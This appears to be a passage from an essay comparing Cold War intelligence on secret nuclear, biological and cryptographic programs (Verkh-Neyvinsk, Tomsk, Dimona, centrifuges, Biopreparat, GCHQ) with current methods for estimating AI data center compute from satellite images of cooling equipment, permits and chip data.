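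The ratio for electricity was the least reliable. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) reconstructs the capacity of each Soviet enrichment plant. At the end of 1957, around the time of the *Ogonëk* photograph, the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk could probably have made a little over 4 tons of weapon-grade uranium a year. Its power supply, roughly 900 megawatts, would have been enough for 13 tons a year at 600,000 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. An analyst who knew the power almost exactly but assumed that ratio would therefore have overestimated the plant's output by a factor of three.

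American estimates of total production were more accurate than this. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of a declassified estimate, reports that the equivalent of 76,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium had been produced by mid-1961. If capacity grew steadily between the dates Podvig gives for each plant, the true figure was very roughly 60,000. The American forecast for mid-1966 was 285,000 kilograms, while the same calculation gives less than 200,000.

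Bukharin finds that even in 1965, American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants but was very unsure of their efficiency, and therefore of their output. Photographs and grid analysis could not show how efficient the plants were, because that depended on the machinery inside the buildings and on how the Soviets ran it.

Podvig also reports that upgrades between 1958 and 1962 doubled the capacity at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and that the Soviets then began to install centrifuges, which use far less power. An analyst who kept using the 1957 ratio would have been increasingly wrong, even with good electricity figures. But refitting an enrichment plant took years, whereas an AI developer can change how much its chips produce by changing its code.

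## Aerial photographs and the need to know where to look

The U-2 pilot who photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1959 knew where to fly, and the photographs confirmed the estimate of the site's power supply. Two years earlier, the CIA had much less information when it planned its first U-2 flights over atomic sites in Siberia and central Asia. The U-2 took its best photographs looking straight down, and these covered a strip only five miles wide. To photograph the whole Soviet Union this way, U-2s would have needed to fly about 1.7 million miles, even if no strips overlapped and the sky was always clear.

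In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls the dilemma he faced when he chose the atomic targets. The CIA wanted the flights because it knew so little about the region, but it was unlikely to photograph a site unless it already knew where the site was.

The Soviets had set off some twenty bombs in eight years at their nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, but the Americans could not place any of the explosions to within thirty miles. Lowenhaupt asked the Air Force to average the seismic positions of the five largest. The average fell in featureless desert seventy miles west of the city, and the planners adjusted a flight between two other targets to pass over that spot. On 22 August 1957 the pilot flew directly over the test site, four hours before the Soviets dropped a half-megaton bomb there. Finding the site took some luck, because averaging five independent positions would only have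 cut an error of thirty miles to about thirteen.

### A tailor and a fur hat

The atomic site near Tomsk was at the limit of the U-2's range, so the pilot would have no time to search for it. The Soviet government had closed the city to foreigners in 1952. Western attachés had photographed a uranium plant at Novosibirsk from the Trans-Siberian Railway, but they could not do the same at Tomsk. By 1957 the useful evidence consisted of a hat and three reports from Germans who had been there.

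Two of the reports were weak. A blacksmith had heard local people joke that the town should be called "Atomsk". Another man had heard of a secret enterprise that made "fillings for atomic weapons", but his interrogator noted that he had a very poor memory and seemed to be mentally ill.

The third report came from a prisoner of war who worked as a tailor in 1949 in a small factory about twelve kilometres north of the city. He said that some 12,000 prisoners passed through the baths of a nearby camp within eight days that spring and went to work in a fenced area between his factory and the village of Iglakovo. Officers from the construction staff came to him to have their uniforms fitted. His supervisor told him that the fenced area would become an atomic energy plant.

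A CIA officer had obtained the fur hat in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its outer surface, and the uranium was slightly but definitely enriched. It contained no detectable uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so it had not come from fallout or been through a reactor. Tests for plutonium and radioactive iodine were also negative.

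Somebody near Tomsk was therefore handling enriched uranium. A workshop making bomb parts might have released it, but Lowenhaupt thought the operation was much too large for that and concluded that it was an enrichment plant. The hat could not be used to find the exact location, since its owner could have picked up the dust anywhere in the area. Lowenhaupt relied on the tailor instead, and centred the target on the place where the 12,000 prisoners had gone to work.

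A U-2 photographed it in clear weather on 21 August 1957. The tailor had been right.

### Five months with the Tomsk photographs

The pictures showed a complex of about 40 square miles, with a large power station, buildings for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, a reactor area and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium. One reactor was already running, and the Soviets were building two more. Lowenhaupt had taken the negative tests on the hat as evidence against a reactor. The hat had given good evidence of one Soviet activity at Tomsk, but the negative tests were poor evidence that others were absent. However, the hat had left the city at least a year before the flight, so the reactor may not have been running then.

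The photographs did not show how long each plant had been operating or when the unfinished ones would start. Analysts needed those dates to estimate production, because a plant makes twice as much material in four years as in two. In the spring of 1958 they questioned a defector who had served in a construction brigade at the site from July 1955 to February 1956. He cleared up many of the dates and told them that the new city was called Berezki, or Birch Woods.

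Good photographs of Soviet atomic plants were harder to interpret than Lowenhaupt had expected. The Soviets had designed their plants from scratch, so the buildings did not look like American ones, and one interpreter spent five months on the Tomsk pictures.

At a conference in Geneva in September 1958, the Soviets showed a film about a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". Lowenhaupt writes in *Somewhere in Siberia* that within seconds the reactor area seemed familiar from the U-2 photographs. The Soviet delegation did not intend to give away copies, so American reactor engineers went to the showings and photographed the screen.

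The film showed the inside of the reactor building but not its dimensions, which analysts could get from the U-2 photographs. Frank McKeon, a CIA analyst, counted 2,100 fuel-rod positions on a control panel in the film. He then noticed a fuel rod hanging on a wall, which he could follow from one picture to another and locate relative to the windows. Photo-interpreters could then use the building's known size to calculate that the reactor was 37 feet across. Its fuel rods were about 8½ inches apart, close to the 8 inches that analysts expected in a graphite reactor of the type used to make plutonium.

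The analysts also used the film to estimate plutonium output. The Soviets said that each reactor produced 100 megawatts of electricity at an efficiency of 22 percent, which would leave about 350 megawatts of waste heat. But the film showed four cooling towers, one of them apparently a spare, and the analysts knew from Soviet technical literature that similar towers in Tomsk could each remove at least 200 megawatts. Three working towers implied about 600 megawatts of waste heat and an efficiency nearer 15 percent. At a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, a reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat for 80 percent of the year would make about 200 kilograms of plutonium, compared with 130 kilograms at the efficiency the Soviets had announced.

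Photographs did sometimes reveal things that nobody was looking for. The flight over Semipalatinsk, on its way to other targets, photographed a modern town of 20,000 people on Lake Balkhash, which turned out to be the headquarters of a test range for antimissile weapons. A new town in the desert was easy to spot, but interpreters did not find the uranium mines at Bystrovka in the same mission's film for another year.

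### How the United States learned about Dimona

According to declassified records, diplomats, businessmen and a visiting professor played a larger part than U-2 flights in discovering Israel's secret reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert.

Israel signed its secret nuclear agreement with France in October 1957 and started digging early the next year. In *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, Cohen and Burr (2015) show from diplomatic and intelligence documents that American officials received hints of the project almost at once. In April 1958 Ernst Bergmann, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, told an American diplomat that Israel planned to build an "experimental" reactor. Intelligence analysts assumed he meant the small research reactor that an American company was already building at Soreq under a public agreement.

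In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Norwegian officials told the US Atomic Energy Commission about the sale in June, without giving the quantity. The memo recording this went no higher than the middle levels of the commission and the State Department. The CIA did not see it until December 1960, although the agency had learned of the deal from elsewhere some months earlier. A secret source also reported on the Negev site in mid-1959, but according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, analysts discounted the report because other information in it was demonstrably untrue.

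The earliest explicit reference to the project in the declassified documents comes from an employee of American Machine and Foundry, the company that built the Soreq reactor. In late July 1960 he told the US embassy in Tel Aviv that the French were helping to build a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba, the nearest large town to Dimona. He had heard this from the director of an Israeli oil company and understood that the work had been going on for about two years. The embassy's report took some weeks to reach the nuclear specialists in Washington. They started looking more closely at the site and found that they had overlooked several earlier reports.

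The American ambassador, Ogden Reid, saw the construction from a helicopter that September. When someone on board asked what it was, their host, an Israeli Treasury official named Addy Cohen, said it was a textile plant. An embassy telegram from December 1960 dates a similar remark to a flight in February, so he may have said it more than once. Cohen told the Americans in December, "that was our story at the time", but in 2015 he recalled making it up on the spot.

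The answer was plausible because there was a real textile factory nearby. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960), a news agency report giving the Israeli side, suggested that visitors had pointed at the real factory and received a correct answer. Cohen's account contradicts this. The article is more convincing on how visible the project was. Anyone could see the construction from the road, busloads of workers left Beersheba for the site every morning, and French engineers drove cars with French number plates. Reid had seen the site without finding out what it was.

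That autumn, American attachés photographed Dimona from the ground while the State Department sent questions to its embassies. A French atomic official flatly denied that his agency was helping Israel build a power reactor. But the Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site Near Beersheba* (1960) records that by 17 November the commission's internal intelligence review had carried an item about an Israeli reactor under construction. On 25 November Secretary of State Christian Herter told the British ambassador about unconfirmed reports of a reactor for making plutonium.

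Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, was then returning from Israel, where he had advised on nuclear education. On 1 December he told officials in Washington that Israel was training far more specialists than its declared program needed. Someone at a research institute had also let slip that one laboratory expected to work with grams of plutonium, which upset Gomberg's guide. The National Security Archive calls his testimony the final "proof" of the project. It was probably more important as evidence of the reactor's purpose than of its existence, since the Atomic Energy Commission and Herter already knew about the reactor.

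On 8 December the US intelligence agencies stated as fact that Israel was building a reactor complex near Beersheba. They judged that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose". Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed President Eisenhower and the National Security Council the same day and passed around photographs of the site that an Army attaché had taken.

### The disputed U-2 photographs

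The U-2 may have photographed Dimona long before this. According to *The Samson Option* (Hersh, 1991), a book on Israel's nuclear program, the CIA's photo-interpreters recognised the reactor almost two years before the official discovery. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the CIA's photographic unit, and his colleague Dino Brugioni told Hersh that they had been watching that part of the Negev because the Israeli air force had a bombing range there. In 1958 they noticed a fence around a barren area, a new road from Beersheba and deep digging.

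Interpreters first took the Israeli site at Dimona for a place to test ammunition. The concrete footing for a round dome convinced Lundahl that it was a reactor. He recalled showing Eisenhower the photographs in late 1958 or early 1959 and expecting a request for more detail, which never came. He and Brugioni concluded that the White House had decided to ignore the site.

No written record of this briefing has been found. Lundahl said that Eisenhower allowed no notes at U-2 briefings, which would explain the missing record but also makes the story hard to check. The dates are also uncertain, because Lundahl remembered giving the same information to Lewis Strauss while Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, a post he left in mid-1958.

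In January 1961 the intelligence agencies completed a post-mortem on why they had taken so long to recognise the project. It attributed the delay to reports that officials had lost or misunderstood, and did not mention the U-2. That omission is weak evidence against Lundahl and Brugioni, because the post-mortem had a fairly low classification, which may have ruled out any mention of the aircraft. Cohen and Burr find Hersh's account persuasive but want government records to support it. They call it "still a puzzle" how much the photographs showed and who saw them.

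Historians cannot easily settle this from the film. The government released U-2 negatives without an index of flight paths or the areas they covered, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassified U2 Photos Open a New Window into the Past* (2019). Researchers have to photograph the original negatives at an archive in Maryland. Middle East Eye's *Cold War and ancient cities* describes a single flight over the region in October 1959 that produced more than 6,000 pictures.

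The interpreters' memories are specific enough that they probably saw the construction early. It is less certain that they recognized it as a reactor at the time, since they were speaking some thirty years later, when they knew what it was. If they did recognize it, very few people were told. The officials who investigated the embassy's report in 1960 apparently had no independent source to confirm it. Even in Hersh's version, the cameras were over that stretch of desert because of the bombing range.

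### Seeing a reactor and knowing its purpose

By December 1960 the Americans had plenty of photographs of Dimona, but they still had to infer what it was for. Bergmann was now saying that Israel was building a research reactor of 10 to 20 megawatts. The Atomic Energy Commission doubted that his account was complete, because the power lines and the dome looked too big and Israel had kept the project so secret.

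Its analysts could see two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart. They thought the critical item was a tall cylinder in the more advanced area. If it was an unfinished exhaust stack, it probably belonged to an air-cooled plutonium reactor like one at Marcoule in France, and that reactor might start by mid-1961. If it was a water tank, the main reactor was probably under the dome in the other area and would start later.

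The analysts calculated that Dimona could make anything from 4 to 90 kilograms of plutonium a year, depending on the type of reactor. At 8 kilograms for a "significant quantity", that is enough for anything from one bomb every two years to eleven bombs a year. They thought Dimona was most likely a 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor making about 30 kilograms a year. Israel told the Americans later that month that the reactor's capacity was 24 megawatts. Hersh reports that French engineers who saw the plans thought its cooling ducts and waste facilities were suited to two or three times that capacity. Satellite images of data centers leave a similar uncertainty, since they show a building's size and cooling equipment but not what its chips are computing.

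To make a bomb, Israel also needed a chemical plant to separate the plutonium that the reactor would produce inside its spent fuel. American intelligence reported on 2 December 1960 that the project included such a plant, without explaining how it knew. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe this as the only known American report to say so outright. When Eisenhower's advisers discussed Dimona on 19 December, his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, was still unsure whether there was a separation plant. Later estimates, until at least 1967, treated the plant as something Israel had yet to decide on.

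Brugioni told Hersh that the interpreters worked out what a second excavation at Dimona was for by comparing the layout with Marcoule, where the French had a separation plant. They also tried to estimate the size of the underground work by measuring the piles of earth, until the Israelis began hauling it away in covered trucks. Once the builders had covered the excavation, aerial photographs could show only the surface.

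The plutonium separation plant at Dimona was on six levels underground. According to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), Israel completed it by 1965 and was making weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. American scientists toured Dimona in April 1967, after Israeli staff had spent weeks disguising parts of the site, and reported that it had no separation plant "in existence or under construction".

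## Secret programs that left weak traces

American officials took more than two years to recognise Dimona, even though it had a dome, heavy power lines and busloads of workers. Other secret programs left much less for outsiders to notice. Centrifuges let a country enrich uranium without a large power supply. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in ordinary-looking institutes, and British government mathematicians made a major discovery that required no building.

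### Centrifuges and the missing power line

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder of uranium gas that spins very fast in a vacuum. The spin pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall, so the gas nearer the centre contains slightly more uranium-235. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that one centrifuge separates the isotopes by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The factor is at most 1.004 for a stage of gaseous diffusion, the older method that the Soviets used at Verkh-Neyvinsk. Uranium therefore reaches weapon grade after 30 to 40 centrifuge stages, compared with more than 1,600 diffusion stages.

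Centrifuges also came to use far less electricity. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect both how much uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit for gaseous diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges. A diffusion plant has to compress the gas again at every stage, while a rotor in a vacuum loses little energy once it is up to speed.

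Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, calculates that enriching 25 kilograms of uranium to weapon grade, enough for one bomb, takes about 4,700 separative work units in an economically run plant. Modern centrifuges could do this in a year on an average of 27 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply. Such centrifuges could match the 1957 capacity of Verkh-Neyvinsk on 4 or 5 megawatts instead of roughly 900. That is far less than the 150-megawatt margin of error in Charles Reeves's estimate of the plant's power supply.

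Early centrifuges were much less efficient, but they were already easy to hide. *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960), a secret study at the American enrichment complex in Oak Ridge, examined whether countries such as Sweden, Israel or Cuba could make a bomb this way. Its first design had 2,400 centrifuges and made enough uranium for at least one bomb a year. It used 3 megawatts, or about 3,000 kilowatt-hours per unit, slightly worse than diffusion. But a diffusion plant needs its full run of stages however little it makes, so nobody would build a very small one. The centrifuge plant would cover half an acre and could run on diesel generators. Levin and his colleagues thought concealing it "should present no problems".

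*Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, 1964), a second secret study, compared six centrifuge designs and estimated that a small plant would need 0.5 to 8.4 megawatts of power. Its assessment of whether a plant could be kept secret was more cautious. If a country had no uranium ore, adequate inspections would probably rule out a secret plant. A country with little industry would need foreign suppliers and advisers, and probably could not keep the project completely secret. The study also listed key items that could show that a country was building a centrifuge plant.

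Purchases are a weaker clue if a country can make the machines itself. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Kemp contrasts a plant of such centrifuges, which would fit in a school cafeteria, with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). The Oak Ridge plant had forty-four acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

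Centrifuge plants are also harder than diffusion plants to detect by their heat or leaked gas. According to Wood and colleagues, a diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre, while a centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a canteen. Infrared cameras cannot pick out the heat from a centrifuge plant. Very little uranium gas escapes because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure. The escaped gas is undetectable more than a few kilometres away, so searching the air is practical only for someone who already knows roughly where the plant is.

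Iran received its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987, and its program stayed secret until people outside government revealed it in August 2002. Inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, probably from imported equipment. Environmental sampling worked well at close range, but only after inspectors had been told where to look.

Kemp proposed a better target, the plants that make the uranium gas. Their pipes run above atmospheric pressure, so the gas leaks out and reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a dust that does not occur in nature. Kemp estimated that a plant supplying one bomb a year would release about 10 grams of the gas a day. At 200 to 300 kilometres downwind, the dust would make up about one part in a billion of the particles in city air. Some instruments are that sensitive, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work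 on such a mixed sample. The leak rate came from a single American plant of the 1960s, and a careful builder could filter the exhaust. Kemp's later review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, concluded that because of such countermeasures, long-term verification would have to rely on other methods.

In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp notes that traditional intelligence still has some chance of finding a secret program, because producing bomb material takes many people and a lot of time. He adds that this intelligence is unreliable in closed societies like North Korea.

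A secret centrifuge plant is the closest nuclear counterpart to a secret AI data center, since in both cases outsiders have to find a building they do not know about. However, the two differ in how much power they need. Centrifuges became easy to hide because a bomb requires a fixed amount of enriched uranium, and the electricity needed to produce it fell to almost nothing. AI developers have no fixed goal, so when chips become more efficient, they usually buy more of them and train larger models. As a result, the largest data centers still need power on the scale of the old diffusion plants.

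### Biopreparat and the purpose of a building

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile germ weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did make medicines, but it also became the centre of the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees.

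Biopreparat's institutes and factories were large, and satellites could photograph them. But a fermenter that grows anthrax looks the same as one that grows bacteria for a vaccine or a pesticide, and both kinds of work need sealed laboratories, animal houses and filtered air. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat had a row of 20,000-litre fermenters for making anthrax in wartime. In peacetime the plant was kept ready but did not build up a stockpile. Even an observer who knew the plant's exact capacity could not have deduced from it what the plant was for or how much it had made.

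The clearest physical trace came from an accident at a different organisation. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 64 people died. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some leading Western scientists found this believable for years. Outside researchers could not interview the families and map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

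In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British officials that his institute and many others worked on weapons, and that Soviet scientists had developed antibiotic-resistant plague. The program he described was reportedly about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. He also changed how many British and American analysts saw the program's purpose, because they had doubted that any country would want germs as a strategic weapon.

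After Pasechnik's account, inspectors could make sense of the buildings. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and more production capacity than the official explanations justified. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and refused to answer some questions. The visitors found no weapons but left convinced that the program was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, left for the United States the same year.

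A company that runs secret research in a well-known data center is in a similar position to Biopreparat, because outsiders can see the site but not what it is used for. Two important differences help the observer of the data center. Every AI chip that serves a customer is unavailable for research at that moment, so it is at least possible to estimate research use by subtracting customer use from the total. Satellite analysts had no such total for Biopreparat. An AI researcher can also resign and join a competitor, while Pasechnik had to flee his country to talk. But Pasechnik was reporting a treaty violation, and an AI company that moves chips from customers to research usually breaks no law, so its employees have less reason to tell anyone.

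### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. For a large army this meant delivering and guarding enormous numbers of keys. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, began to think that sharing a secret key might be unnecessary. By January 1970 he had proved that the receiver could in principle publish one key for encoding messages and keep a different one for decoding them. He did not know of a mathematical function that would do this in practice.

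Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in one evening. In his scheme, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use this number to encode a message, but decoding requires the two primes, and nobody knew a practical way to recover them from a large enough product. Cocks was at home, where security rules did not allow him to write down his work, so he kept the solution in his head until the next morning. A few months later, his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

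This work involved no purchases, construction or unusual use of computers. GCHQ shared it with its American counterpart but made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public keys and a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same system as Cocks. Nobody outside had noticed that GCHQ was about two years ahead on Williamson's method and four years ahead on Cocks's.

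Researchers outside GCHQ ended its lead when they rediscovered public-key cryptography, but their work did not reveal that GCHQ had got there first. Diffie heard a rumour and went to see Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would not give him the details. GCHQ made the history public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, when the secret was no longer worth protecting.

An unannounced improvement in how a company trains its models is more like Cocks's evening at home than like any weapons program, because the company has only an idea and some code to hide. But Cocks could check his answer by reasoning, while AI researchers generally have to test theirs on chips. GCHQ also put its discovery in a safe, whereas an AI developer would normally use a better training method at once. Customers might then notice the improvement in the next model, even if they couldn't tell where it came from.

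### What lists of exposed programs leave out

Known cases can't show how often secret programs are detected, because they leave out any program that stayed hidden. The Soviet test, the Urals power grid and the reactor at Dimona make detection look fairly reliable, if sometimes slow. But if twenty secret programs have come to light, the detection rate could be 100% if there were no others, or 50% if another twenty stayed hidden, and the list of known cases would be the same. Programs with large factories are also more likely to be on that list, which makes factories seem more necessary to a secret program than they are.

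Some of the known programs almost escaped detection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under international inspection, without the inspectors noticing. Iraq's program occupied buildings next to sites the inspectors visited. It was discovered only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and might otherwise have stayed secret for years.

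Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, attribute past success in detection to the difficulty of obtaining bomb material and the visibility of large nuclear plants. Their model of the contest between hiders and detectors starts with illustrative values of 50 for detection and 20 for evasion, reflecting a consensus that detectors are well ahead. If that consensus comes mainly from known cases, it is probably too optimistic.

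Baker accepts that the public would not know about a well-kept nuclear secret but gives two reasons to think that few remain. Governments want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, and a secret weapon provides neither. Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs, but they are two of only ten countries that have acquired such weapons. Governments also change, and new leaders may have reasons to reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

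These are good reasons to believe that no country has a large secret nuclear arsenal. They are less convincing for programs that failed or stopped early, which would have produced no weapons to deter anyone with. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, names Sweden and Italy among the countries that developed centrifuges but never built weapons. A country that did the same in secret would have had little reason to announce it.

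The argument from deterrence mostly fails for discoveries that need no factory. A new way to break a code is useful only while the other side keeps using the code, and a better training method gives a company an advantage only while its rivals lack it. Prestige is still a reason to disclose, but an AI company can impress investors and customers with what its model does without revealing how it trained the model.

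A change of leadership is also less likely to expose a secret AI training method than a secret nuclear program. A government that inherits a nuclear program has reactors to dismantle and bomb material to guard, and it may want foreign inspectors to confirm that the program is over. A new chief executive who inherits a training method has only files, and has reason to keep them secret while they are still worth money. Outsiders are more likely to learn the method because someone else discovers it independently, as happened with public-key cryptography. Competitors could then catch up, but they still might not learn how long the first company had been ahead.

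Secrets disclosed voluntarily offer a partial check on the selection problem, because they became public whether or not anyone had detected them. In 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, announced that his country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons program since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert. Before GCHQ made its announcement in 1997, outside cryptographers had heard only a rumour.

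## What can be seen of a data center from outside

Like the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and unlike Clifford Cocks's work at home one evening, a large AI data center has physical signatures that can be seen from outside. Its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat and would soon fail without cooling. The cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the nonprofit research institute counts the fans in such photographs to estimate a site's compute.

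### Finding a site

The researchers at Epoch AI usually know roughly where to look before they open a satellite image. They hear of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county by eye and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The news served as a cue, as the tailor's story did at Tomsk. Sometimes they find a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

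From above, a data center looks like a warehouse or a factory, a large box with a flat roof. The researchers distinguish data centers from these other buildings by three kinds of equipment around them. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side. A substation brings in power from the grid, and in the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. Any one of these can appear at an ordinary industrial site, but the three together are fairly distinctive.

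Local permits often give details that the pictures don't show. An American developer normally needs an air quality permit for a data center's diesel generators. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Generator capacity can be a good guide to a site's peak power, since many owners want enough backup to keep everything running in a blackout. But the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that. The plans described in a permit can also change, and many places do not publish permits.

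### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of a unit's fans, to estimate how much heat the unit can remove. An overhead photograph of one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. For these 14 fans, the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling, or about 15 megawatts per fan.

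A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Under a standard industry conversion, every three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers should be able to remove about 212 megawatts. The estimate from the photograph was less than 1 percent below that figure.

The next step goes from cooling to IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment. Lights and power supplies also give off heat, so the formula includes an allowance for them:

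IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The permit does not confirm this inference from cooling capacity to computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page that tracks the site's construction, lists each finished building at only 79 megawatts of IT power, well under half of what seven towers could cool. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling for hot days, breakdowns or later growth. Analysts can therefore measure a building's cooling capacity almost perfectly and still be unsure how much power its computers use.

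IT power then has to be converted into a number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

The overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking that support the AI chips. For Google's chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would therefore need 1,740 watts in total, and 79 megawatts would run about 45,000 of them. If each chip can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100, which is roughly true of Google's TPU v7, the building has the compute of about 104,000 H100s.

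Photographs of the roof don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The type greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. In Epoch AI's figures for Omaha, the three finished buildings have the same IT power, but the first, opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, opened in 2026, has 111,000. A fifth building, expected in 2028, would have about 400,000. The pictures would look the same if Google had filled the third building with older chips or has since replaced those in the first.

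American analysts had the same difficulty with the machinery inside Soviet enrichment plants. Data center analysts have one advantage because chip makers publish the power use and speed of their chips, so an analyst only has to learn which chips the owner has.

### Errors and gaps

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably uses between 71 and 140. By comparison, Charles Reeves gave a margin of 15 percent for Verkh-Neyvinsk. The factor of 1.4 applies only to power, and any mistake about the type of chip adds to the error in compute.

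Some evidence suggests that the method is about this accurate. In two cases the researchers learned a site's true cooling capacity, and their estimates were nearly perfect. In others they had a reference figure, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and the cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of it. However, they had adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs it.

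Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model currently cannot handle this design, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

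An analyst can also estimate power from the size of the building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) does this for American sites whose capacity is unknown, using a machine learning model whose inputs include floor area and climate. Floor area is easy to measure, but it would be a poor guide if one company packed far more chips into a building than another. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained the focus on cooling: "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful."

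The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of total power, some based on direct reports and others on cooling or chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 large American data centers in November 2025, which together held about 15 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of global AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

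Compute can be missing from the database without being secret. The researchers mostly start with the largest sites and work down, know the United States best, and leave out most data centers that opened before 2024. They also warn that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. People who live nearby may know about many of these smaller sites.

### Construction and operation

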